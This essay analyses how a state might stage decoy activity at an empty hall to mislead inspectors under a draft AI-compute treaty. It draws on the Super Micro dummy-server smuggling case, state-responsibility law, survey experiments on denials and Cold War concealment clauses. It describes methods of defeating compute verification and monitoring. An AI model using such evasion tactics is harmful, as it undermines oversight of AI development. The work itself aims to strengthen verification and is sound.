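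The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in South-East Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, and that Super Micro shipped them to the company through Taiwan. The company then allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. It allegedly spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025, and servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in about three weeks in April and May 2025. The $510 million is more than 16 times the value of State A's hidden cluster.

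Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. They held back shipments and began audits, according to the summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so the buyer would appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it had bought.

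The auditors would also want to see the servers, which had allegedly gone to China. According to prosecutors, the group faked compliance by filling the buyer's warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. The Department of Justice published photographs of some that stood in a warehouse during a company audit in August 2025.

Prosecutors say the group reused some of the dummies when US Commerce Department officials came to check the buyer's purchases in December 2025. Before that visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker in the warehouse. The two men unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and put the dummies back into Super Micro boxes. The Department of Justice released stills from the footage. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported by The Indian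 Express.

It is less clear how well the display worked. The Department of Justice describes the second staging only as "an attempt to pass" the inspection. Super Micro's chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the scheme had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team. But he had an interest in presenting Super Micro as a victim, and his staff would look less careless if federal officials had been fooled too.

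Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The March indictment charged each man with three conspiracies: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun admitted to all three and to conspiring to obstruct justice, The Indian Express reported. He pleaded under a deal with prosecutors, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that any promise to cooperate remains undisclosed and that the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

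Neither Liaw nor Chang has received a verdict. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November 2026, but the court postponed it to March 2027, according to Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026). Some press reports still gave the old date in October. Liaw's lawyer had told the court on 10 June that a grand jury had ordered Super Micro to hand over documents, some of which might help the defence.

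Sun's plea establishes that he took part in the conspiracies, but it does not prove every detail of the indictment, and Liaw can contest all of it. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the alleged conduct broke its own rules. In August 2026 the company announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). It also dismissed some sales and technical staff for breaking its policies. Prosecutors are still investigating. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* reported in December 2026 that they had asked Nvidia for information about diverted Super Micro products.

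Almost every kind of evidence discussed above appears in the case. The leases were records of purpose, though allegedly false. The men prepared the dummies just before an inspection, timing that fits only staging. The same replicas turned up at two checks. One participant has pleaded guilty. The clues also come from different sources, including a camera, a set of documents and a defendant, so they are more independent of one another than two rumours from the same office would be.

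Insider evidence from outside the criminal case is much weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew about illicit* describes a civil suit in which investors quote a former employee. The employee claimed it was "widely known" inside Super Micro that an executive had to leave after asking Nvidia to release chips with serial numbers linked to the diverted ones. The company says she left voluntarily. The claim concerns what colleagues believed, and the investors who quote it want money from the company. But investigators could check it, because it refers to emails and serial numbers.

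An earlier review shows how easily a check can miss a violation. After Super Micro's auditor resigned in 2024, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade export controls. According to Gerut, court records date the alleged smuggling to the same period. The review used a small sample and also covered other questions, but its clean result was very weak evidence that Super Micro's servers were staying where they should.

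### Where the comparison with an AI treaty breaks down

The dummy servers were much easier to recognise as fakes than State A's empty halls would be. A replica that cannot compute has no ordinary use in a warehouse of supposedly working machines, and inspectors can expose it by opening it or asking someone to switch it on. Similar checks would find nothing fake in an empty hall. The case therefore makes decoys like State A's look easier to expose than they would be.

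The case is a better guide to what State A might do at a declared site where some of the chips on the register have gone elsewhere. State A would have to fake compliance there, and the continuous monitoring in the MIRI draft treaty would give inspectors an advantage over officials who visit a warehouse once. Replicas would use no power and produce no results. Drafters could learn from the case that inspectors should make the hardware run a task and never rely on labels and serial numbers alone.

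American investigators could also arrest suspects, demand company documents and offer plea deals, which no treaty agency could do inside State A. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California, but Chang stayed out of their reach, and prosecutors called him a fugitive. Nearly everyone who knew about State A's staging would also be out of reach, because their government would not want to hand them over, so the agency would depend on the few who chose to leave.

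The defendants were private individuals, and prosecutors say they acted for profit. The indictment did not have to connect the dummies to any government. A national court will decide the case under one country's laws, and no other state votes on the verdict.

Finally, exposure came late. The $510 million in servers had allegedly gone to China by mid-May 2025. The company audit came three months later, the Commerce inspection in December, and the indictment ten months after the shipments. Sun still faces a prison sentence despite the delay, but State A would have its trained model long before any indictment was unsealed.

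The Super Micro case came to prosecutors' attention, but successful displays don't lead to indictments, so nobody can use it to estimate how often inspectors recognize that a warehouse is full of dummies. Super Micro's own staff had doubts about the buyer, held up its orders and sent auditors, and the alleged scheme still ran for about two years.

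## Tying the staging to a government that denies it

State B has to connect the empty hall to State A, whereas American prosecutors did not have to connect the dummy servers to any government. Suppose State B can show that somebody fitted out the hall to look like a working data centre. State A will deny any part in it, and the evidence State B needs will depend on how State A denies it.

### Three denials

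State A can say that nobody staged anything and that the hall is a failed business. It can admit that the hall was a sham but blame the company that owns it. Or it can say that a rival, perhaps State B itself, planted the evidence.

Proof that the owner never meant to install chips rebuts the first denial, but it does not show who wanted the hall built. To rebut the second, State B needs signs that officials gave orders, such as payments from a ministry or security officers in the site's visitor log. Timing can help again. Under the MIRI draft treaty, a government with a concern notifies the other government, the agency's director-general and the Executive Council, but not the company. If the hall becomes busy a day after the notice, somebody who knew of it probably told the owner. That person may well work for State A, but the governments on the Council also knew, and any of them could have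 leaked it.

A private company that owned the hidden cluster would have the same reason to distract inspectors as a government would, so motive alone can't show that State A ordered the staging. State A's behaviour after the staging is exposed is better evidence. A government that a company has deceived will usually want to seize the records and question the managers, and it loses little by letting inspectors join in. If State A had ordered the staging, it would want to keep those managers away from inspectors. It might put one of them on trial for show, so the agency should ask to interview the suspects itself.

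State B also has to take the third denial seriously, because people do plant evidence. In early 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. The agency compared their format and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government, and in March it told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. In 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and some of the malware's code resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that somebody had forged the resemblance. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

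A rival could hardly build a large hall with its own power supply on State A's territory unnoticed. It could much more easily forge a contract or bribe a witness, so the risk of fabrication is greatest for the evidence that links the hall to the government. If that link rests on one hacked file, State B should give the agency the original file, explain how it was obtained, and look for matching records that a forger could not have reached, such as those of a foreign supplier. State B needs these checks for its own sake too, because a third country that wants State A punished could have planted the file for State B to find.

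State A may also change its denial. This is suspicious, but an honest government may have spoken before it knew the facts. The change is more damaging if State A had vouched for something specific. For example, if its officials certified that they had checked the company's accounts and customers, they will struggle to claim later that a foreign intelligence service ran the site.

### When a state answers for a company

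The usual starting point in law is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts. International courts often rely on its articles, although they are not a treaty and the General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001. A state is generally not responsible for what private people do, but the articles list exceptions, and three of them matter here.

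- State organs: a state answers for its ministries, army and intelligence services, even when an official exceeds his orders. If an intelligence officer rented the hall, State A could not escape by calling him a rogue.
- Direction or control: a state answers for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- Later adoption: a state answers for private conduct that it afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iran did this after students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it.

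State A is unlikely to adopt as its own staging that it denies, so if no official took part directly, the argument will be about whether the state directed or controlled it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, reads this exception narrowly. In 1986 it held that financing, training and equipping the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

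By that standard, State B needs more than proof that a state bank lent the company money, or even that the state owns the company. The commission's commentary calls for evidence that the state used its ownership to bring about the particular result. A message from a ministry telling the company to run the cooling plant while satellites were overhead would be enough, but a government trying to escape responsibility would avoid writing one.

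A treaty can avoid this problem by making each state responsible for everything that happens on its territory. The MIRI draft treaty does this for AI development. Under the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, each party must "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders, must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits, and must "ensure" that every large chip cluster is in a declared facility. If inspectors find State A's hidden cluster, State A cannot defend itself by showing that a private company owns it.

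The same text requires less of the parties on deception. It bans them from deliberate concealment but does not require them to stop companies from deceiving inspectors. State B would therefore have to prove State A's role in the staging under the general rules, though it would not have to prove State A's role in the cluster.

Drafters could close this gap with a duty to prevent, investigate and punish attempts by anyone to mislead inspectors. But if State A were automatically liable for every staged site, a rival could put it in breach by planting one. A fairer test would be whether State A took reasonable steps to prevent the staging and investigated properly once it knew. Both are easier to check than whether it secretly ordered the staging. State A could still fake a convincing investigation, but it would have to involve its police and courts, which would increase the number of people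 who might talk.

### How much proof a court would want

Two ICJ judgments show how much State B could prove with indirect evidence. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and dozens of sailors died. Albania denied laying the mines or knowing about them. Britain could not prove who had laid them or investigate freely on Albanian soil.

In its 1949 judgment the Court held that Albania's exclusive control of its territory did not by itself make it responsible or shift the burden of proof. But because such control makes direct proof hard to get, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence, as long as the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court inferred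 that Albania knew about the minefield and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines.

State B could reason in the same way. If State A's soldiers guard the only road to the hall and its officials approved the power connection, State A can hardly claim it noticed nothing. But this shows only that State A knew. Britain won because Albania had a duty to warn shipping, and State B would need the treaty to impose a similar duty on State A to report or stop the deception.

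The second case, which Bosnia brought against Serbia, set a stricter standard. Bosnian Serb forces, which Serbia had supported with money and weapons, killed thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. In 2007 the Court ruled that exceptionally grave charges require evidence that is "fully conclusive", including evidence that the state was behind the act. It found that the killings were genocide but that Bosnia had not proved Serbia directed them. It did hold Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and to punish those who committed it.

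Nobody knows whether the Court would treat staged activity as an equally grave charge. Staging activity in an empty hall is trivial compared with a massacre, but State B would be accusing State A of helping to conceal something that the treaty's drafters think could kill everyone. If State B accuses State A of ordering the staging, State A will insist on conclusive proof. State B might do better to accuse it of failing to stop or investigate the staging. That charge is less satisfying, but Bosnia's experience suggests that State B would be more likely to win.

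The MIRI draft leaves disputes to its Executive Council and does not say how much proof the Council needs to find a violation. Since even protective actions need only "credible evidence", a party could use force based on evidence that the ICJ might reject in a damages claim. A better text would require more proof for more serious consequences.

### Evidence that State B cannot show

State B may have better evidence than it can publish. An intercepted call between a minister and the company's owner could prove State A's involvement, but if State B published it, State A would learn which line was tapped and stop using it. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the "disclosure dilemma". Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) explain in *Can you have it both ways?* that the dilemma helps the accused, because other governments cannot check a claim based on secret intelligence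 and so may not believe it.

A government can also stay silent to keep a dispute from growing. Pischedda and colleagues give the example of the Korean War, when the United States concealed intelligence that Soviet pilots were secretly fighting, because a public accusation could have widened the war. State B might also stay silent if it feared that exposing State A would end the treaty.

Carnegie and Carson argue that an international agency can ease the dilemma if governments trust it to keep secrets. A government can show the agency its evidence, and the agency can check it and report a conclusion without revealing the source. The MIRI draft provides for this with an Information Consolidation division that must protect state secrets and offer confidential channels. But the decisions rest with the Council, whose members may include State A's patron. If members insist on seeing the evidence,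 State B faces the same dilemma again. The draft could let the secretariat certify that it has seen and tested the original material. Reluctant members would then have to say they distrust the agency, which is harder than saying they distrust State B.

State B can also use secret intelligence to find evidence that it can publish. An intercepted call may name a contractor, and the contractor's invoices may be available from a supplier abroad. This takes time, and State A's hidden cluster needs only about three weeks. But the staged hall will still be there afterwards, so the delay harms the search for the cluster more than the case about staging.

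The ICJ has done little to discourage secrecy. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, and the Court did not treat the refusal as evidence against it. In the Bosnian case, Serbia handed over defence council minutes with passages blacked out, and the Court declined to demand the full text. State A could probably withhold its own files with little consequence unless the treaty let the Council count a refusal against it.

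Secrecy cannot explain every disagreement about who is to blame. After attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman in 2019, the United States blamed Iran and tried hard to persuade Japan and Germany. According to Pischedda and colleagues, both still thought the evidence insufficient, although they are close American allies with whom Washington could have shared intelligence.

### What denials achieve in experiments

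Historians have noticed that governments often deny what everybody can see. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argued in 2018 that plausible deniability was never very plausible, and that leaders now accept implausible deniability because the ambiguity is useful. If they are right, State A could benefit from a denial that few people believe. Several survey experiments have tested how people react to such denials, with conflicting results.

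The least encouraging result for State A comes from Pischedda and Cheon's *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*. In May 2022 they asked 854 US residents to imagine an explosion at a NATO base in Poland that supplied weapons to Ukraine. Everyone read that intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was the likely culprit but had not ruled out an accident. Some then read that Russia claimed responsibility, and the rest read that Russia denied it. The denial made no statistically significant difference to support for an air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine or for war against Russian forces there. But it made people less willing to give in to Russia's demand to stop supplying the weapons.

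In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) found that a government's denial can reduce support for a tough response to an attack. They ran three experiments in which US residents read that a foreign navy had sunk two American oil tankers. In the first, 954 participants were told that independent observers had identified the attacking ships as Iranian. Support for a tough response was almost 14 points lower on a 100-point scale when Iran denied the attack than when it claimed responsibility. The second experiment, with 477 participants, named Qatar instead, and the effect was about 50% larger, probably because people were more willing to believe a denial from a friendlier country.

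The third experiment, with 492 participants, is the most useful for State B. It named Iran again but added eyewitnesses, satellite images and intelligence from several governments. The effect of the denial shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and was not statistically significant by the usual test. Good public evidence therefore removes most of the benefit of lying, so secrecy puts State B at a serious disadvantage. Even then, the denial made people less certain that Iran was responsible, and slightly reduced support for condemnation and sanctions, the kind of measures the Council would be deciding on.

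The different attackers may partly explain why the two teams disagree. War with Russia could become nuclear, so many of Pischedda and Cheon's participants may have opposed it whatever Russia said. Bloch and McManus expect denials to matter less when the attacker is strong, because fear of escalation already discourages a harsh response. If so, a denial would add little protection for a nuclear-armed State A.

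State A's deception would not target the Council's other members in the way it targets State B, and whether people's own country is the target affects how readily they blame a suspect. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller gave 402 US adults a story about a bombing that intelligence agencies and the media attributed to a fictional terrorist group. When nobody claimed the attack, 51% of those who read that it targeted their own country confidently blamed the suspects, compared with 34% of those who read that it targeted a foreign one. Anger seemed to account for about a quarter of this gap, which disappeared when the terrorist group claimed responsibility.

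Participants had the same evidence in both versions, so the angrier group was more certain without being better informed. State B should consider this before dismissing the Council's doubters as cowards, because its own ministers, embarrassed by an empty hall, might be too quick to blame State A.

Working through a private company may protect State A more than the denial itself. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy about an attack on American forces in Somalia. In the version where the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27% preferred an armed strike on Iran. Only 7% preferred one when the attacker was an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, although 71% of the cadets who read this version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. Most cadets still wanted to hit back, but at the group. By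 analogy, governments might penalise the company that owns the hall and not State A.

But the scenario contained no Iranian denial. Some cadets may reasonably have thought that a sponsor deserves less blame than a state that attacks with its own army. The cadets' written answers also often mentioned fear of a larger war, which would be a weaker reason to spare State A if the proposed penalty were only an extra inspection.

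All these experiments are about violence, and most participants were ordinary Americans. A staged hall kills nobody, so it would cause less anger, and few voters would follow the argument. Research on broken agreements is a closer match. *Strategies of Contestation* (Morse and Pratt 2022) argues that leaders accused of breaking international law contest the charge to protect their image at home. It divides that image into morality, performance, lawfulness and allegiance. State A could defend its lawfulness by disputing what the treaty requires, or appeal to allegiance by presenting the inspection as a foreign attack on the nation.

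Morse and Pratt's later work, *Smoke and Mirrors* (2026), covers both the American public and diplomats from around the world, and the two groups responded in similar directions. International organisations could weaken the effect of some of a government's messages, but they had more trouble when the government claimed excusing circumstances or disputed the law. Blaming a company is an excuse of this kind. The agency could therefore rebut State A's claim that nobody staged the hall and still fail to persuade diplomats that the government was at fault.

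### What deniability protects

Deniability would do little to protect State A's reputation with governments that have good intelligence. They can reach their own conclusions, and a denial they know to be false gives them another reason to distrust State A. Deniability would help more with foreign voters and with governments that see only the published evidence, especially if State A is on good terms with them.

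It would give State A stronger legal protection, but only against the charge of staging. Without an order, a payment or an official on the site, State B would probably fail to prove direction or control. But under a text like the MIRI draft, State A is responsible for the hidden cluster whoever owns it. State B should therefore not spend months proving who ordered the staging if the same investigators could be looking for the cluster.

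State A's friends may benefit most, since they can cite the lack of proof and do nothing. But not every government that withholds blame is looking for an excuse. Pischedda and colleagues note that after the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine was destroyed in 2023, only Syria and Belarus, both allies of Russia, blamed Ukraine. Several of Ukraine's supporters accused Russia, but Ukraine's four main aid providers, the United States, Germany, Britain and France, did not. Those four had no wish to protect Russia, so at least some of them may have had real doubts.

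State B has to know whether a reluctant government doubts that State A was responsible or is protecting it, because better evidence can persuade only a government that has real doubts. Before releasing anything more, State B could ask each reluctant government what would convince it. If a government names a bank record, receives it and then asks for something else, State B can stop revealing secrets to that government.

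## Which treaty obligations staging would break

Suppose State B can prove that State A's officials ordered the empty hall. State A could then admit it and ask which rule it broke, since the treaty limits chips and the hall has none.

This defence is stronger than it sounds. Arms control treaties often forbid a state to hide its weapons or interfere with the other side's monitoring, but it is much less clear that they forbid a state to display a weapon it does not have. State A's hidden cluster is concealment (hiding something real), which breaks almost any treaty that limits chips. Its empty hall is simulation (showing something false), and whether that breaks a treaty depends on the wording.

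### Four treaties between Washington and Moscow

The usual wording goes back to the 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers, which came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). In Article V, reproduced in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to deliberately hide things from them. Three later treaties kept both promises but changed the second: SALT II, which was signed in 1979 but never entered into force; the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles; and New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026.

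| Treaty | What it forbids | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | "Deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by national technical means | Existing construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices |
| SALT II (1979) | The same, with a definition based on the purpose of the measure | The same practices, and tests of devices that help missiles get past defences |
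| INF Treaty (1987) | "Concealment measures" that impede such verification | Cover during normal training, maintenance and operations in deployment areas |
| New START (2010) | "Concealment measures" that impede such verification, including at test ranges | Cover at missile bases, and shelters against the weather |

The ban on interference hardly applies to a decoy. "Interference" suggests blinding a satellite or jamming a radar, but a satellite that photographs State A's hall is working normally and returns an accurate picture of a building. State B would have to argue that the hall is a form of concealment.

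That argument would be difficult to make under SALT I, because to conceal something normally means to hide it, and an empty hall hides nothing. State B could reply that decoys hide a real site among false ones. But it would then have to show that a real site existed, which it could do only after finding the cluster, when it would no longer need the charge of staging. If State A had no cluster and built the hall only to embarrass State B, the reply would fail.

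State B has a better case under SALT II. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the statements the negotiators attached to the treaty, one of which defines deliberate concealment measures as those carried out "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification" by national technical means. Because the definition depends on purpose and does not mention hiding, a decoy meant to waste satellite analysts' time would fit it.

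Another statement exempts tests of penetration aids, which are decoys and other devices that a missile releases to confuse missile defences. The negotiators would have had little reason to include this exemption if the ban could never apply to a decoy. They may only have been cautious, though, and State A's lawyers would insist that a "concealment measure" has to conceal something. Still, a decoy would probably have breached SALT II if the accuser could prove what it was for.

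The INF Treaty and New START dropped the word "deliberate", so an accuser had less to prove about motive. But they did not repeat SALT II's definition, so "concealment" kept its ordinary meaning. That would have made a decoy alone harder to treat as a violation of either treaty, but a false display of compliance would have been easier. For the first few years of the INF Treaty, each side could ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of shelters at certain missile bases and move the missiles into view. A government that rolled out dummy missiles would have broken that duty, whatever "concealment" meant.

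### Rules for look-alikes

Negotiators also wrote rules under which an object that resembled a limited weapon could count against its builder's quota, whatever the builder intended. Under SALT II, once a side had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, nearly every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of multiple-warhead missiles. The Soviet Union also had 31 tanker aircraft of the same type as one of its heavy bombers, and it would have had six months to modify them so that they were visibly unable to do a bomber's job.

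The INF Treaty used inspectors for the same purpose. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of the banned SS-20. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years and watched every lorry that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026).

An AI treaty could require states to declare any building with enough power and cooling for a large cluster, whatever it contained. State A's undeclared hall would then break the treaty, and State B would not have to prove why State A built it. If State A did declare the hall, it would have to give a purpose that inspectors could check, and the hall would attract much less suspicion.

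A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips needs roughly 1.5 megawatts, including its servers and cooling. A rule strict enough to cover buildings that draw that much power would also apply to many ordinary data centres, cryptocurrency mines and factories. States could limit the burden by asking only for a short entry in a register, but the agency would still need staff to check the entries.

### The MX missile and its 4,600 shelters

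State A could point out that the United States once planned a far larger deception and defended it as compatible with arms control. From 1979 the US Air Force worked on a scheme to protect its new MX missile from a Soviet first strike. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes 200 missiles hidden among 4,600 concrete shelters. Each missile would have had its own cluster of 23 shelters, spaced about a mile apart. Lorries would have moved missiles and decoys between the shelters so that Soviet planners would have to attack every shelter. The official term for this concealment was "preservation of location uncertainty".

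The scheme could coexist with a ban on concealment because SALT II limited the number of launchers and did not require either side to reveal where each missile was. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported the Defense Department's claim that MX would be "fully verifiable". Crews would assemble the missiles in an area that satellites could watch and drive them to the clusters on a special road. Barriers would close off the clusters, and moving a barrier would leave an unmistakable trace. Soviet analysts could therefore count the missiles going in without learning which shelters they ended up in.

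The Air Force also planned two openings in each shelter roof, which crews would uncover at least once a year so that satellites could see inside. The barriers and openings together would have added about $1 billion to the cost. GAO doubted that the openings were necessary, since the controlled assembly should already have prevented the United States from adding missiles undetected.

According to *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the OTA study, the Soviet government also objected that each shelter was a fixed missile launcher, and SALT II banned new ones. The US government replied that a shelter could not launch anything without a separate launcher and its support equipment. The chapter also questioned whether such systems would remain verifiable, because a country with thousands of spare shelters could secretly add missiles, and the other side might have great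 difficulty detecting them afterwards. President Reagan cancelled the shelters in October 1981, so the two governments never had to settle the dispute.

The United States had a stake in the question, but its reasoning is useful. Decoys can be compatible with verification if the other side can still check whatever the treaty limits. The Air Force announced that it would use decoys and wanted Moscow to know that most shelters were empty. State A, by contrast, wants State B to believe that its hall is full, and it gives State B no other way to count the chips. The MX plan is therefore a precedent only for declared decoys, which would be useless for provoking an accusation.

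### Duties to cooperate

Treaties with international inspectors usually require states to cooperate, which goes further than banning concealment. The Chemical Weapons Convention has several such requirements. Members must cooperate with the convention's organisation in all its functions. If one member asks another about a possible violation, the other must reply within ten days with enough information to answer the doubt. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance.

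A state with a decoy chemical plant could easily demonstrate its compliance by letting inspectors search the whole building and find nothing. It would be at greater risk of breaching the convention when answering questions. If it claimed that the building was a failed fertiliser factory, it would commit a breach by giving false information where the convention required a real answer, even if the building itself was allowed. A more careful government could truthfully reply that the building contained no chemical weapons and say nothing about why it was there.

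The accuser would then have to rely on the general duty to cooperate. A government that sets out to waste inspectors' time is not cooperating in any ordinary sense, so the accuser would have a good argument. But the convention's Executive Council would have to apply a vague duty to conduct that the text does not mention. A decoy alone probably breaches the convention, and one supported by a false answer almost certainly does.

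The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its agreements with states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons on a standard text, INFCIRC/153. The text requires the state and the agency to cooperate to facilitate safeguards, which are checks that the state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. A state could argue that safeguards do not cover a decoy building that contains no nuclear material. The agency could answer that the decoy drew its inspectors away from material elsewhere, but that argument would be convincing only if the agency could show that this had happened. The case for a breach is therefore weaker than under the chemical convention.

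A more useful provision for cases like this in INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA's board report a state to the UN Security Council without proving that the state broke a rule. The board can do so if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. An AI treaty with a similar rule would let State B avoid the argument about what counts as concealment. State B would only have to show that the treaty's inspection agency could no longer verify that State A had not diverted chips, although one empty hall would rarely be enough to show that.

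### Good faith and material breach

If no specific clause covers the hall, State B can turn to the general law of treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out most of it, and many of its rules also bind states that never joined, such as the United States. Article 26 requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the ICJ said this means applying a treaty reasonably and in a way that allows its purpose to be realised. Staging suspicious activity to mislead inspectors is hard to reconcile with that duty.

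However, the ICJ also held in 1988, in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, that good faith does not create obligations where none would otherwise exist. State B therefore has to connect State A's bad faith to something the treaty already requires, such as answering a question about the site. If State A answers on time with an invented story, it has performed that duty in form only. If the treaty never obliged State A to explain itself, State B would have little to connect the bad faith to.

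State B may also want to call the staging a material breach, which would let other parties suspend or end the treaty. Under Article 60, a breach is material if the state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". The test is the provision's importance, so a violation that caused little damage can still qualify. The International Law Commission, which drafted the text, explained in 1966 that a secondary provision can be essential if a state regarded it as necessary for the treaty to work.

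A rule that protects inspections should meet this standard, because the preamble of the MIRI draft treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, recognises that the treaty's stability depends on the parties' ability to verify compliance. But State B must identify a provision that State A violated. If none covers the hall, the staging cannot be a material breach, whatever State A's motives were.

The remedies are also awkward, because State A wants to train a forbidden model and suspending the treaty might make that lawful. When a party breaches a treaty with many parties, Article 60 lets all the others suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as a serious violation of a disarmament treaty might, any party except the violator can suspend its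 own obligations. State B would do better to use the treaty's own penalties, which Article 60 leaves in place.

### Resolution 1441

The UN Security Council used much stronger language for Iraq in resolution 1441, which all 15 members voted for on 8 November 2002. The resolution declared that Iraq was already in material breach of its disarmament obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply, and demanded a complete declaration of its weapons programmes within 30 days. Paragraph 4 defined a further material breach as false statements or omissions in the declaration, and failure to comply with the resolution and cooperate fully in carrying it out.

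A decoy would have been a false statement only if Iraq had mentioned it in the declaration. But it would have been hard to describe as full cooperation, so the second part of the paragraph would probably have applied. However, the word "and" joins the two parts, so Iraq could have argued that a further breach required both a false declaration and a failure to cooperate.

Accusers under an AI treaty could not count on having a text like this. The Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without that state's consent. It was also enforcing the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, which Iraq had accepted after losing a war. The resolution singled out Iraq after years of disputes between Iraq and UN inspectors. State A would have joined the AI treaty voluntarily, on the same terms as every other member, and would start with a clean record.

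Under the Vienna Convention, a "material breach" allows states to suspend a treaty, but here the American and British governments argued that Iraq's breach revived an earlier authorisation to use force. Other governments disputed this. Drafters of an AI treaty could borrow the useful part of paragraph 4, the rule that false statements to inspectors are a violation, and leave out the phrase "material breach", which led to the argument about war.

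### From two parties to many

The clauses on concealment and interference come mostly from agreements between two governments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed an Uppsala University database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that all seven bans on concealment and all ten bans on interfering with national technical means were in bilateral treaties. They conclude that protecting national technical means in a multilateral AI treaty would be new.

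That conclusion goes too far, because some multilateral treaties do contain such bans, although Washington and Moscow negotiated most of the well-known examples. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, contains both bans in Article XV. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also forbids its parties to interfere with national technical means. The database must either omit these treaties or classify their clauses differently.

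Treaty wording works differently between two parties than among many. The United States and the Soviet Union both had good satellites, so each gained from a rule that protected satellites. They also had a private forum, the Standing Consultative Commission, where they could argue about what the rule meant. Under SALT II, the commission could discuss ambiguous situations and even accidental interference with verification. A government could use the commission to complain about a strange building without accusing the other side of a breach.

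Many parties to a global AI treaty would have no comparable satellites and would depend on the agency's inspectors, so a clause that protects only national technical means would do little for them. The members of the MIRI draft's Executive Council would have to vote on the meaning of words that the two Cold War superpowers could leave vague. The version by Scher and colleagues is closer to the Cold War model because it gives special weight to independent verification by the United States and China.

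### What the MIRI draft treaty would make of the empty hall

The MIRI draft copies SALT I's ban on deliberate concealment almost word for word but omits SALT II's definition of the term. It also forbids states from concealing chips, splitting up clusters to avoid the rules, or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. State A's hidden cluster violates several of these provisions, but the hall does not clearly violate any of them because it contains no chips.

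No article of the draft bans evasion of verification in general terms, though a passage on whistleblowers lists it among the things people may report, which suggests that the drafters regarded it as wrong. The ban on concealment covers satellites and other national technical means but not the agency's own work, so State A could send the agency a false informant without breaking it. Each state must keep its chip register accurate, so State A would break the treaty by listing chips that did not exist. An accused state must provide clarification within five days, but the text does not explicitly require the clarification to be true.

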